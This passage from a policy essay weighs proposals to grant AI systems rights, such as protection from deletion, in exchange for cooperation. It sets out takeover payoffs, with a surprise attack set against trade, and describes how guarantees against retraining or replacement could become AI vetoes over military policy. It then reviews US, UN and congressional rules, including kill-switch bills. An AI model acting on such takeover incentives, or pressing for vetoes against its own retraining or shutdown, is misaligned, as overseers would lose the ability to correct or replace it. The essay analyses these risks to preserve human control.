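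Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be deleted would not solve this, because it would not be credible. Such a right benefits the AI at people's expense, so the AI would expect people to withdraw it later. This is the same commitment problem that made soldiers doubt a new democracy's promises about pay.

Trade gives both sides a reason to keep cooperating. In a simplified example, a surprise attack earns the attacker 10 once, while honouring contracts earns each side 4 per round, or 12 over three rounds. The rights would come with duties, which might forbid an AI to improve its own capabilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein concede that none of this would restrain a system so powerful that it gained nothing from trade and risked nothing in a fight.

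The system would also need to trust the courts. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* raises the possibility that AI systems would not trust human judges to enforce the systems' rights against people.

### Guarantees that become vetoes

A guarantee reassures an AI system only if later governments cannot easily withdraw it, so the guarantee could itself become a reserved domain. Pinochet's protection from dismissal reassured the Chilean army, but it also prevented elected presidents from choosing the army's commander.

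Salib and Goldstein consider a similar objection, that granting AI systems rights too early might be irreversible. They reply that people would unite to override the rights if AI systems did something frightening, such as attempting a takeover. That reply is weaker if AI systems gain vetoes slowly, because they might never do anything frightening enough to unite people.

The proposed duties are also poorly suited to military AI systems. A ban on investing in weapons would do little to restrain a system that already operates them. Property rights could give the system an income outside the government's budget, as army-owned businesses did in Egypt and Myanmar.

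The danger depends on what the government promises. It can promise to store a retired model or pay a foundation and still run the policy area as it likes, but if it promises never to retrain or replace a system, it gives up control of the area as well.

People also disagree about when to make guarantees. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while the outcome is uncertain. Society would lose these deals if it followed what the paper describes as a common view and put off long-lasting agreements until it knew more about a world with advanced AI. This argument could justify promising compensation early, but it is a poor reason to give up the power to replace a military system.

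### Current and proposed rules

American policy on autonomous weapons focuses on the people who use them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, and it does not cover software that writes intelligence assessments or plans supplies.

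Rules on buying AI deal more directly with dependence on suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. These terms stop a supplier from vetoing lawful uses, but they don't settle who decides whether a secret use is lawful. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor by making sure their data and models can be moved to another. The memorandum exempts national security systems, where dependence could do the most harm. Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for competing suppliers for those systems, but this does not preserve human skills.

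The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under their mandate, government experts were to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's 2026 review conference. The mandate did not specify whether the agreement would be binding, and because the talks work by consensus, a single state can block a text. Rules on human control of attacks would also leave much of a ministry's dependence on planning and intelligence software unchanged.

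In Congress, three major proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe how they differ:

| Proposal | What it would require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations of advanced models, relying on independent organisations | There would be no binding federal safety standards |
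| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Approval before release would not help an agency replace a model it already uses |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies and compliance with federal safety standards; the regulator could also require human oversight and limits on the growth of capabilities | Most measures would not take effect for 18 months |

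The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Senator John Kennedy also planned an AI "kill switch" bill in September, but senators expected none of the AI bills then under discussion to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).
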